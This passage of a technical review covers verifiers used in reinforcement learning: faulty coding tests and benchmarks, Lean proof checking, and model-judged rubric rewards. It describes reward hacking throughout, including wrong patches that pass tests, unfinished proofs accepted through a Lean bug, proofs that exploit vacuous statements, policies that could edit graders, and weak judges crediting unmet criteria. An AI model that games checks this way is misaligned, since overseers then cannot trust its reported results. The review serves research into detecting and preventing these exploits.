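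Many of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were not wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 of them and found real bugs in only 47.6%. The others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or resource limits. The real bugs seem to have been mistakes the model already made before training. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow during training, even when Zhang trained two other models for 800 steps.

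If a wrong program and a correct one both pass the tests, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it cannot favor the wrong one. The danger is greater when only wrong programs pass. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program earned a reward, every rewarded program failed the extra tests.

The result may not hold for larger models or longer programs. Training with either test suite also raised scores on the held-out problems by only two or three points, so there was little improvement that weak tests could have reduced.

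He et al. found a larger effect on competition problems. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with tests from the existing TACO dataset and once with their own. The model solved 38.5% of the benchmark problems before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with the new ones. With ten attempts per problem, the scores were 56.2%, 57.1% and 64.8%, in the same order. The benchmark has only 105 problems, so the two trained models differ by two or three problems on the first measure and eight on the second. TACO's tests also rejected about a fifth of the correct programs in one comparison, and those rejections may have done more harm than MBPP's missing tests.

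### Tests built around one fix

Agents that work on real software need larger tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub issues that developers have already resolved. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and submits a set of changes called a patch. The developers' own fix is called the gold patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two kinds of hidden test that the agent's patch must pass. Some fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch has not broken anything else.

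OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. Its tests still reject some correct solutions and accept some incorrect ones.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests and regraded the patches of the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Stronger tests can also be unfair if they are tied to details of the gold patch. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an inspection before the regrading found new tests of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks. Yu and colleagues revised or removed them.

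In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested how many tasks would accept a wrong patch when a model was trying to write one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. The first version of the audit gave 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted, the model had only reproduced the correct fix. Rajan now runs each patch alongside the gold patch and counts it only if the two behave differently.

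Some of the remaining patches may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on a case described in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attackers also saw the first lines of the gold patch, which a policy in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

Wrong patches are less common when the agent is trying to solve the task. Rajan examined 873 patches from data used to train a coding agent, all of which had passed their tests but differed from the gold patch. On a case described in the issue, 19.4% behaved differently from the gold patch. After a further review by a language model, 6.9% counted as wrong fixes. That is a share of accepted patches, so it doesn't conflict with the 22.4%, which is the share of tasks that accept at least one wrong patch.

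Tests can also reject a correct patch for fixing the issue differently than the developers did. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of those tasks. These faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the full benchmark.

In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working patch that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those in the description. For example, SymPy's developers fixed three problems in one set of changes, but the task describes only one of them.

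Such tests reward a model for remembering the gold patch. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not name, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks.

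OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken because of overly strict tests, missing requirements, weak tests or misleading descriptions. In October, the benchmark's owners published a repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, after 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. About half of these tasks had faults in the grading software or environment, 141 had tests with unstated requirements, and 34 had tests that were too weak or checked incidental details.

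Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, so very few of them can still reject every correct solution. But a high score doesn't measure how many wrong solutions pass. Rajan tried to pass 100 of the repaired tasks with wrong patches, and 23 still accepted one.

Training sets have similar faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. Language models wrote alternative fixes and ran each task's tests on them. In 1,091 tasks (48%), the tests rejected a fix that was judged valid in the audit.

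### When a model writes the tests

Writing more tests by hand is slow, so developers often ask a language model to write them. Unlike a missing test, which lets wrong programs through, a faulty test usually rejects correct ones. If a model made the specification error of writing 7 as the expected output for [7, 7, 3], the suite would reject every correct version of `second_largest` and accept the buggy one.

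Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches found in the audit. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. Six of the bad tests that were examined more closely had errors such as a wrong import path and an expected result opposite to the documented behavior. Rajan also cites *SWEPatchTest* (2026), in which only 9.21% of model-written suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

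The all-pass rule makes this worse, because one faulty test can keep every correct program from earning the reward. If each of ten tests has an independent 95% chance of being right, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are right.

Asking another model to review the tests is unreliable. In Rajan's experiments, a model judged whether each new test would block its target patch. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the test on both patches, and only 31 were right.

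### Generating harder tests

He and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having a model write the inputs but not the expected outputs. Their method, HardTestGen, has these steps:

1. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly.
2. It writes programs that generate larger random inputs. If the answer is a category such as yes or no, it writes a separate generator for each category, so that the tests include all of them.
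3. It describes some plausible but flawed solutions and writes programs that generate inputs on which they would fail or run too slowly.
4. It writes a program that checks whether each input follows the problem's rules, and invalid inputs are dropped.
5. Up to eight human-written solutions run on the remaining inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the outputs they agree on become the expected ones.

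He and colleagues measured the result with official tests or by submitting programs to the competition sites for a verdict. The table gives the precision and recall of each set of tests, in percent, on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Tests | Precision | Recall | Precision on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 | 79.0 | 17.8 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 | 86.0 | 10.8 |
| Inputs written directly by GPT-4o | 42.4 | 92.3 | 8.0 |
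| Full HardTestGen | 79.2 | 91.7 | 55.9 |

The generated inputs nearly doubled precision compared with directly written ones, with almost no loss of recall. Small inputs rarely expose slow programs, and about 30% of the wrong programs that language models wrote in this study failed because they were too slow. Even with the full method, 44% of the accepted programs on the hardest problems were wrong. The method also needs existing solutions, which were available for 68% of the problems that He and colleagues collected. A new feature in a real codebase usually has only one existing solution, the gold patch.

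### Finding the worst suites

A developer with thousands of test suites needs to know which to repair first. Zhang's audit identifies these before training starts. For each task, it samples 16 programs from the untrained model, takes those that pass the original tests, and measures what share of them fail the extra tests.

This share predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 suites would remove about half of the false positives. In some of those tasks the extra tests were faulty, so someone has to examine both suites. The audit also needs a second suite to compare with, and most tasks don't have one.

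It takes less work to check each test suite by running it on solutions whose correctness is already known. The gold patch, which is the task's reference solution, should pass. This catches faults in both the tests and the software that runs them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a custom grader for SWE-bench that failed the gold patch on 23 of 50 tasks. In nine cases the grader used the wrong program to run the tests, and in three it misread colored text.

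A verifier should reject known-bad solutions. The simplest is the unchanged original code, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) requires each automatically built verifier to distinguish it from the fixed version. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the gold patch passes and an empty patch fails in all 642 of their tasks. The 23 tasks that Rajan broke had met this standard, so this check is too easy to pass. Known wrong patches that pass the existing tests are more useful. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set, Rajan's method produced a new test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails.

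The gold patch is also a weak check on whether tests are too strict, because tests built around it will accept it. A second, independent solution is a better check. When Dan and colleagues added a missing requirement to a task, an engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. Dan's team kept the change only if that solution passed. The SWE-Gym audit also tried to repair tasks by adding missing requirements, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit.

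All these checks assume that the suite runs as written. A policy that can edit the tests or the grader can earn the reward without solving the task. The remedy is to isolate grading from the agent. Dan and colleagues take only the patch out of the agent's sandbox and grade it in a new container.

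## Formal proofs: a certain verdict on a statement that may be wrong

A formal proof covers every case that its statement describes, whereas a test suite only samples a program's behavior and a bounded search like VeriEQL's covers databases only up to a certain size. Formal proofs use languages precise enough for a computer to check every step, and much RLVR work uses one called Lean. The reference is a formal statement, and the output is a proof. But the statement is usually a translation of a problem from ordinary mathematical language, and Lean cannot check whether the translation is accurate.

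### Statements as types

In a programming language, a type says what kind of thing a value is. The number 3, for example, is a term of the type "natural number". Lean also treats a statement as a type, and the terms of that type are its proofs. The type 2 + 2 = 4 has a term, while 2 + 2 = 5 has none. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by confirming that the term has the right type, much as compilers for other languages do.

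```
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  simp
```

This theorem states that n + 0 = n for every natural number n, and its proof comes after `:=`. Here `simp` is a tactic, a command that builds a proof term automatically. Tactics are complicated programs and may have bugs, but a faulty term does no harm if the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks finished terms, rejects it.

Authors can write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean then compiles the file with a warning instead of an error. This is useful for work in progress, but a verifier has to check for more than error messages.

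### From a proof to a reward

The policy receives a theorem statement and writes a proof. A program sends both to a server that runs Lean. The compiler executes the tactics, the kernel checks the term they build, and the server reports any errors and any use of `sorry`. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the server reports neither and 0 otherwise.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, use the same chain to guide a finished model's search for proofs. They have the model write several proofs for each proof plan, and part of the plan's score is the share that compile without `sorry`. If one of two proofs compiles, that part is 0.5. The model never sees the compiler's error messages.

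As with programs, the verifier needs a time limit, which can make it reject correct proofs. Kim and Yun (2026) tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often took longer. The 15-second limit gave the best balance and sometimes beat the 30-second limit, perhaps because it favored short proofs.

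### Credit for single steps

An all-or-nothing reward gives 0 to a proof that fails at its last step and to one that fails at its first. Lean's error log shows where a proof went wrong, so a designer can reward individual tactics without training a reward model. Kim and Yun score each tactic as follows:

- 1 if the whole proof is correct
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
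- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

Tactics after the first error count as failures because they continue from an invalid step. Kim and Yun subtract the group's mean all-or-nothing reward from each tactic's score. They then add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only on the tactic's first token, which normally names the tactic.

Suppose two of eight proofs are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the usual advantages are +1.73 for a correct proof and −0.58 for a failed one. In a correct proof, the first token of each tactic gets 1.73 + (1 − 0.25) = +2.48. In a failed proof, it gets −0.88 before the first error and −0.93 from there on. Training therefore makes even the sound steps of a failed proof less likely, and penalizes them only slightly less than the faulty ones.

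The tactic scores matter more when all eight proofs fail. The usual advantages are then zero, but the tactics still get −0.05 or −0.1, so the group provides a training signal. No tactic in a failed proof gets a positive score, so the policy isn't rewarded for padding its proofs with harmless steps.

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate exercises.

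| Model and benchmark | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | With tactic scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Adding tactic scores never did worse than the all-or-nothing reward, but the gains were small. The largest was 1.3 points on MiniF2F, or about three of its 244 test problems. Using tactic scores alone lowered STP-Lean's results to 56.8% and 17.9%. A tactic that runs without error is logically sound but may not bring the proof closer to its goal, just as a program can pass many tests with the wrong approach.

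### Four levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious attempts to trick the checker. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It then describes a series of increasingly strict checks, ending with lean4checker, a program that rechecks stored proofs, and *Comparator*, which also checks that the proof is of the right theorem.

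| Check | What it adds | What a user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean build | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem, and the proof contains no `sorry` | The imported files, including their axioms |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps and extra axioms in everything the theorem depends on | Lean's record of what the kernel has checked |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | That the stored files are well formed and no code has changed the statement's meaning |
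| *Comparator* | Builds the proof in a sandbox and compares its theorem with a trusted statement | Lean's logic and kernel, the sandbox, the tool itself and the trusted statement |

Lean has three standard axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when Lean groups them into classes, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type. If a theorem depends on an unfinished proof, even in another file, its list of axioms also includes `sorryAx`.

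Another entry, `Lean.trustCompiler`, means that the proof relied on the result of running compiled code. The user must then trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and neither lean4checker nor *Comparator* can check such a proof.

The third level is useful because Lean files can run code while they compile, and that code could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending a proof to the kernel. lean4checker reads the stored proofs and has the kernel check them again.

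A valid proof may prove a different statement from the intended one. For example, a file could redefine the symbol `<` just above the theorem, so that the statement looks the same but means something different. To prevent this, the designer gives the tool *Comparator* a trusted file containing the statement. *Comparator* checks that the submitted theorem and all the definitions used in its statement match that file. It can also run a second, independently written kernel, so that a wrong proof would pass only if both kernels accepted it.

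*SafeVerify* does a similar job. It compares a submission with a target file, runs both through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. It doesn't isolate the compilation step, so its documentation suggests doing that separately.

Some tasks leave part of the statement open, which makes them easier to exploit. Suppose the policy must supply a statement A and prove that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true exactly when A is. The designer wants A to be "true" or "false", but the policy can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as A and prove the equivalence in one step. According to the documentation of *Comparator*, which gives this example, such answers always need a further check.

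The Lean Language Reference describes the strictest level of proof checking as necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large rewards. Reinforcement learning resembles these cases because training reinforces any output that passes the check.

### Unfinished proofs that counted as complete

Because of a bug, Lean accepted unfinished proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. Under certain conditions, Lean failed to report that a tactic had left a gap, and the proof counted as complete. The theorem never went through the ordinary kernel check, so the kernel itself was not at fault. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that the bug affected at least three of the model's claimed solutions. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.20.0.

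Vamshi and Yang measured the effect on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, using an older version of Lean. They had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that compiled, then removed the proofs that depended on `sorryAx`. The table shows how many problems the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to solve before and after this check.

| Method and attempts per problem | Before the check | After the check |
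|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts, 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search, 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search, 128 | 44 | 25 |

Raising the number of independent attempts from 32 to 128 added one real solution and four false ones. A rare false positive is more likely to occur when a model makes more attempts, and a policy makes a great many during training.

The check found no such proofs from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover, although their developers had also used reinforcement learning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. But listing the axioms takes only one line of Lean code, so there is little reason to leave this check out of a training reward.

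### Valid proofs of unintended statements

Whether a proof is valid and whether its statement says what the author meant are separate questions. All the checks above concern the first, except that *Comparator* takes the trusted statement as given. Both theorems below are valid:

```
theorem natural (n : Nat) : n - (n + 1) = 0 := by omega
theorem integer (n : Int) : n - (n + 1) = -1 := by omega
```

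Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, although most readers would expect −1 in both cases. The natural numbers have no −1, and Lean's functions must return a value for every input. For the same reason, Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, sets both x/0 and the real square root of −1 to 0. These conventions are harmless to someone who knows them, but they can change the meaning of a translated problem.

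One problem in the FormalMath benchmark compares the numbers of the form a² + 1 with those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. The second expression equals (b − 2)² + 1, so the second set is 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, and contains the first. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so when b is 1, 2 or 3, Lean evaluates b² − 4b as 0 and the whole expression as 5. The second set loses 1 and 2, so it no longer contains the first. The translation has turned a true statement into a false one, which has no correct proof.

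The opposite fault is a vacuous theorem, whose hypotheses contradict each other:

```
theorem vacuous (x : Int) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : 0 < x) : x = 7 := by omega
```

No integer is both negative and positive, so the theorem applies to no integers. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, and the same proof would work if the conclusion were x = 8.

Real examples are harder to spot. Another FormalMath problem concerns a sequence whose terms a(d), summed over all divisors d of n, give 2ⁿ for every positive n. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive. Lean gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1. An early version of the CombiBench benchmark had a similar fault, which its maintainers later corrected. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model's proof of that problem that derives the contradiction and skips the combinatorics.

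False and vacuous statements are both specification errors, but they affect training differently. If a statement is false, a sound verifier rejects every rollout, so the GRPO group gives no training signal and wastes computation. If a statement is vacuous or too easy, GRPO reinforces proofs that avoid the intended mathematics. These proofs are still valid, so the reward is a false positive only if the designer wanted a solution to the original problem and not just to the formal one.

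### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in 13 released versions of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. These versions contain 10,318 entries in total, many of them copies of the same problem. The researchers used small programs that look for known hazards. For example, when a statement contains a − b for natural numbers, one program tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is no larger than a, and reports the subtraction only if the proof attempt fails. Other programs search for counterexamples or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

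The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about natural-number subtraction. The team checked 55 warnings by hand and found that 13 were false alarms. But 398 findings come with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample.

Half of these 398 are axioms in ProverBench's own files, which a policy could cite instead of proving the facts they assert. A fault that appears in several versions of a benchmark is counted several times, so the counts are not error rates. They also leave out faults that can be found only by understanding the original problem. For example, one olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases of equality, but a widely used miniF2F version includes only the inequality.

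Language models can look for such omissions, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known errors or corrections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real.

Experts can misjudge a statement too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give, as an example of a missing hypothesis, a theorem about linear maps that a textbook states only for finite-dimensional spaces. They say that the Lean version, which has no such limit, need not hold. But it holds in every dimension, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement.

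To see how faults affect scores, the team corrected 20 problems whose original statements were impossible to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from 0 to 3 solved and Kimina-Prover-8B from 0 to 2, so the faults had lowered their scores. On ProofNet, the models solved fewer problems after correction because many of the faulty statements had been too easy. If a benchmark contains both kinds of fault, their effects partly cancel, and its total score may look reasonable.

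### Screening statements

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combine several checks to screen translations:

1. A language model compares the Lean statement with the original.
2. A second model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing any comments in the code, and another model compares the result with the original.
3. Where possible, a program evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points and checks that they agree.
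4. Once a proof exists, a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an unrelated, undefined one. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory.

The fourth check would catch the theorem `vacuous`, because the theorem's proof works for any conclusion. Mei and Douglas added this check after a statement with contradictory hypotheses had passed the back-translation check. The numerical check can also miss an error if a formula fails only at a few isolated points, because the sample may not include them.

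A statement passes only if no check rejects it. The table compares this rule with a single check by GPT-5.5; all figures are percentages. FLMF is a set of formulas from the project for which Mei and Douglas developed the checks. Beyond Compilation contains graduate-level problems.

| Dataset | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Wrong among accepted, all checks | Correct but flagged, GPT-5.5 | Correct but flagged, all checks |
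|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLMF | 15.7 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 45.1 |
| Beyond Compilation | 4.4 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 38.4 |
| ProofNet | 14.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 14.7 |

The combined checks let fewer wrong statements through but flagged many more correct ones. That may be worthwhile for training data if a developer has plenty of statements and can discard the doubtful ones. It is less attractive for a library that needs every theorem, since a person has to review all the flagged statements. The improvement was smaller on ProofNet than on FLMF, but the FLMF result may be overstated because the checks came from the same project as FLMF.

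### Valid lemmas that don't help

A long proof consists of many smaller theorems, called lemmas, and a policy can prove lemmas that are true but useless. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, give each theorem two scores from 0 to 4. One measures how complete the proof is, and the other also requires the statement to match its source. They applied this system to a collaborative project to find a way to multiply large integers in fewer than about n log n steps, where n is the number of digits.

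The project had ten main goals, and its website listed five as proved. Three of those proofs established the full claim, and the other two covered only special cases with fixed constants. A single auditor did the review, relying on the website's own record that the proofs had passed Lean.

Mickus also spent two days on one of the open goals with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model proved 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none helped close a remaining gap in the main proof. Two were about the wrong objects because the model had misread what the number 1,152 stood for in the project's data.

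The kernel's verdict was right all 21 times. But a policy rewarded for each new lemma would have earned 21 rewards in this session without making any progress on the goal. A reward for completing the main theorem avoids this problem but is much rarer.

The session also shows how easily notation can mislead. The model wrote 12 to the power 1/7, but Lean interpreted 1/7 as division of natural numbers, which gives 0, so the expression equaled 1.

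### Vetting statements in research mathematics

The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is that every space of a certain highly curved kind is one of the Wolf spaces, a known list. In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) proved part of it and used AI agents to write a Lean version of the main result. The Lean version has about 240,000 lines and uses only the three standard axioms. It also assumes up to 17 results from the literature, because Mathlib does not yet cover enough geometry to prove them.

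The team made these results explicit hypotheses of the final theorem, so a reader can see what the theorem depends on. Checking 17 hypotheses by hand is tedious but feasible. The definitions are harder to check because there are about 500 of them. GPT-6-Astra reviewed a sample of 50 and marked seven for close examination. At that rate, about 70 of the 500 would need close examination, though the team estimates 40 to 50.

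The final theorem could be vacuous, either because the definitions describe spaces that cannot exist or because one of the assumed results is false as written in Lean. Constructing a Wolf space in Lean would rule out the first possibility, but the team has not yet done so.

Daura Serrano and colleagues had GPT-6-Astra look for false assumptions in an earlier version that relied on 48 results from the literature. For several hours, the model tried to prove a stronger theorem that the team believed to be out of reach, or to find a counterexample to one of the assumptions. A proof of the stronger theorem would have suggested that the assumptions were contradictory. The model did not prove the theorem, but it found two false assumptions. One accurately translated an error in the literature, and the other did not match its source.

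The team corrected both and then proved many of the other assumptions in Lean. An automated comparison with the Lean version also found small errors in the written paper. The team regards all this as strong but indirect evidence that the theorem is not vacuous.

The effort needed to vet a statement depends more on the statement than on the length of its proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 has about 17.4 million lines, too many for anyone to read closely. But Mathlib already defined the hypothesis. Mickus and Petkevičius describe how the reviewers used *Comparator* and another tool to confirm that the proved statement matched this definition, and checked the proof with independent kernels.

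OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics, required more human judgment, and a committee of five experts reviewed it. In early November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

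Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

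## Open-ended answers graded by a model: rubrics and preferences

The experts who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof could compare its theorem with a definition that physicists and mathematicians already shared. There is no such standard for answers to a question like "I've had a headache for three days. What should I do?" Many different replies would be good, and no program can check them by running them or matching them with an answer key. To train on such tasks, developers have to define a good answer some other way, and they usually have a language model, called a judge, apply the definition.

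### Two ways to score a reply

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge applies one by one. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula, which ignores the minus signs when adding up weights:

rubric score = (weight of desirable features present + weight of undesirable features absent) / total weight

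Suppose the rubric for the headache question has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Is it true of the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | no |
| Uses plain language | 1 | yes |
| Recommends an unsafe dose of painkillers | −3 | no |

The reply scores (5 + 1 + 3)/12 = 0.75. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, instead subtracts the weight of any undesirable features present and divides by the sum of the positive weights, which gives 6/9, or 0.67. An empty reply would score 0.25 under the first formula and 0 under the second. The choice of formula doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, because for any one rubric, each score is a shifted and rescaled version of the other.

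A rubric gives partial credit, which suits requests with several requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a response may satisfy only some of them, so a single right-or-wrong verdict is too coarse.

A preference score comes from comparisons. People choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns scores that account for these choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

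probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when A leads by 3. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of −50 and −51 also give a 73% chance that people prefer the first reply, so no score by itself means that a reply is correct or even acceptable. If both replies recommend a dangerous dose, people may still prefer the clearer one, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. A rubric score has fixed endpoints, and a score of 1 means that the judge found every desirable feature and no undesirable one, so a designer can choose a pass mark. GRPO needs no pass mark because it only compares rollouts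 in the same group, but it will reinforce the best of eight replies even if all eight are bad. The lack of a fixed scale for preference scores causes more trouble when a developer mixes them with rewards of 0 and 1 from other verifiers.

The two scores also use different standards. A rubric score measures an answer against criteria that the rubric's author wrote down. Other people can inspect and correct these criteria, but they leave out anything the author did not think of. A preference score is based on which answers a group of people chose. Those choices can reflect qualities that nobody listed, but also a taste for long or confident replies, and the score does not separate the two.

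### Whether these rewards are verifiable

Researchers disagree about whether rubric rewards belong in RLVR. Gupta and Joshi include them in their survey of RLVR verifiers, but cover preference models only where they help explain verifier errors. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics as a method for tasks "without verifiable answers", yet compares its method with one from a paper whose title refers to rubric rewards for RLVR. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes a middle position by calling rubric rewards "semi-verifiable".

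Rubric-based rewards can arguably be called verifiable because a rubric turns a vague question about quality into specific ones that a second judge can check, such as whether a reply lists at least three symptoms. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models grade the same replies, and each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of the criteria.

The argument against it is that the verdict still depends on which model gives it. GPT-4o-mini agreed with those three models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with them on only 62% and 68%. Disagreement alone doesn't settle the question, since two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the equivalent rewrites in Xin's audit. But mathematics determined which configuration was wrong there, whereas the question of whether a reply "uses clear language" may have no correct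 answer.

"Semi-verifiable" therefore seems a fair label for rubrics that mostly concern concrete content. It fits preference scores less well. A developer can check whether a reward model predicts people's choices, but a high score doesn't correspond to any specific, checkable fact about the reply.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Training with a rubric can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these faults. They kept the rubric and changed the judge to find the judge's errors, and they had strong judges compare replies with and without the rubric to find omissions from the criteria.

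The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same replies, but its grades were never used as the reward. The table compares the judges' verdicts on the model's replies before this training with the panel's majority verdicts, as percentages of all verdicts.

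| Judge and domain | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Weak, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Strong, medical | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Strong, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Mahmoud and colleagues compared training checkpoints 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the share is 40%.

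With the weak judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because a credit counts as wrong only if the panel is unanimous.

The policy also got worse on other tests. Running out of real improvements could explain the rising share of wrong credits, since errors would make up more of what was new, but it would not explain this decline. With the weak medical judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Larger policies had the same problem. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters got higher scores from the panel, but their share of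 wrong credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

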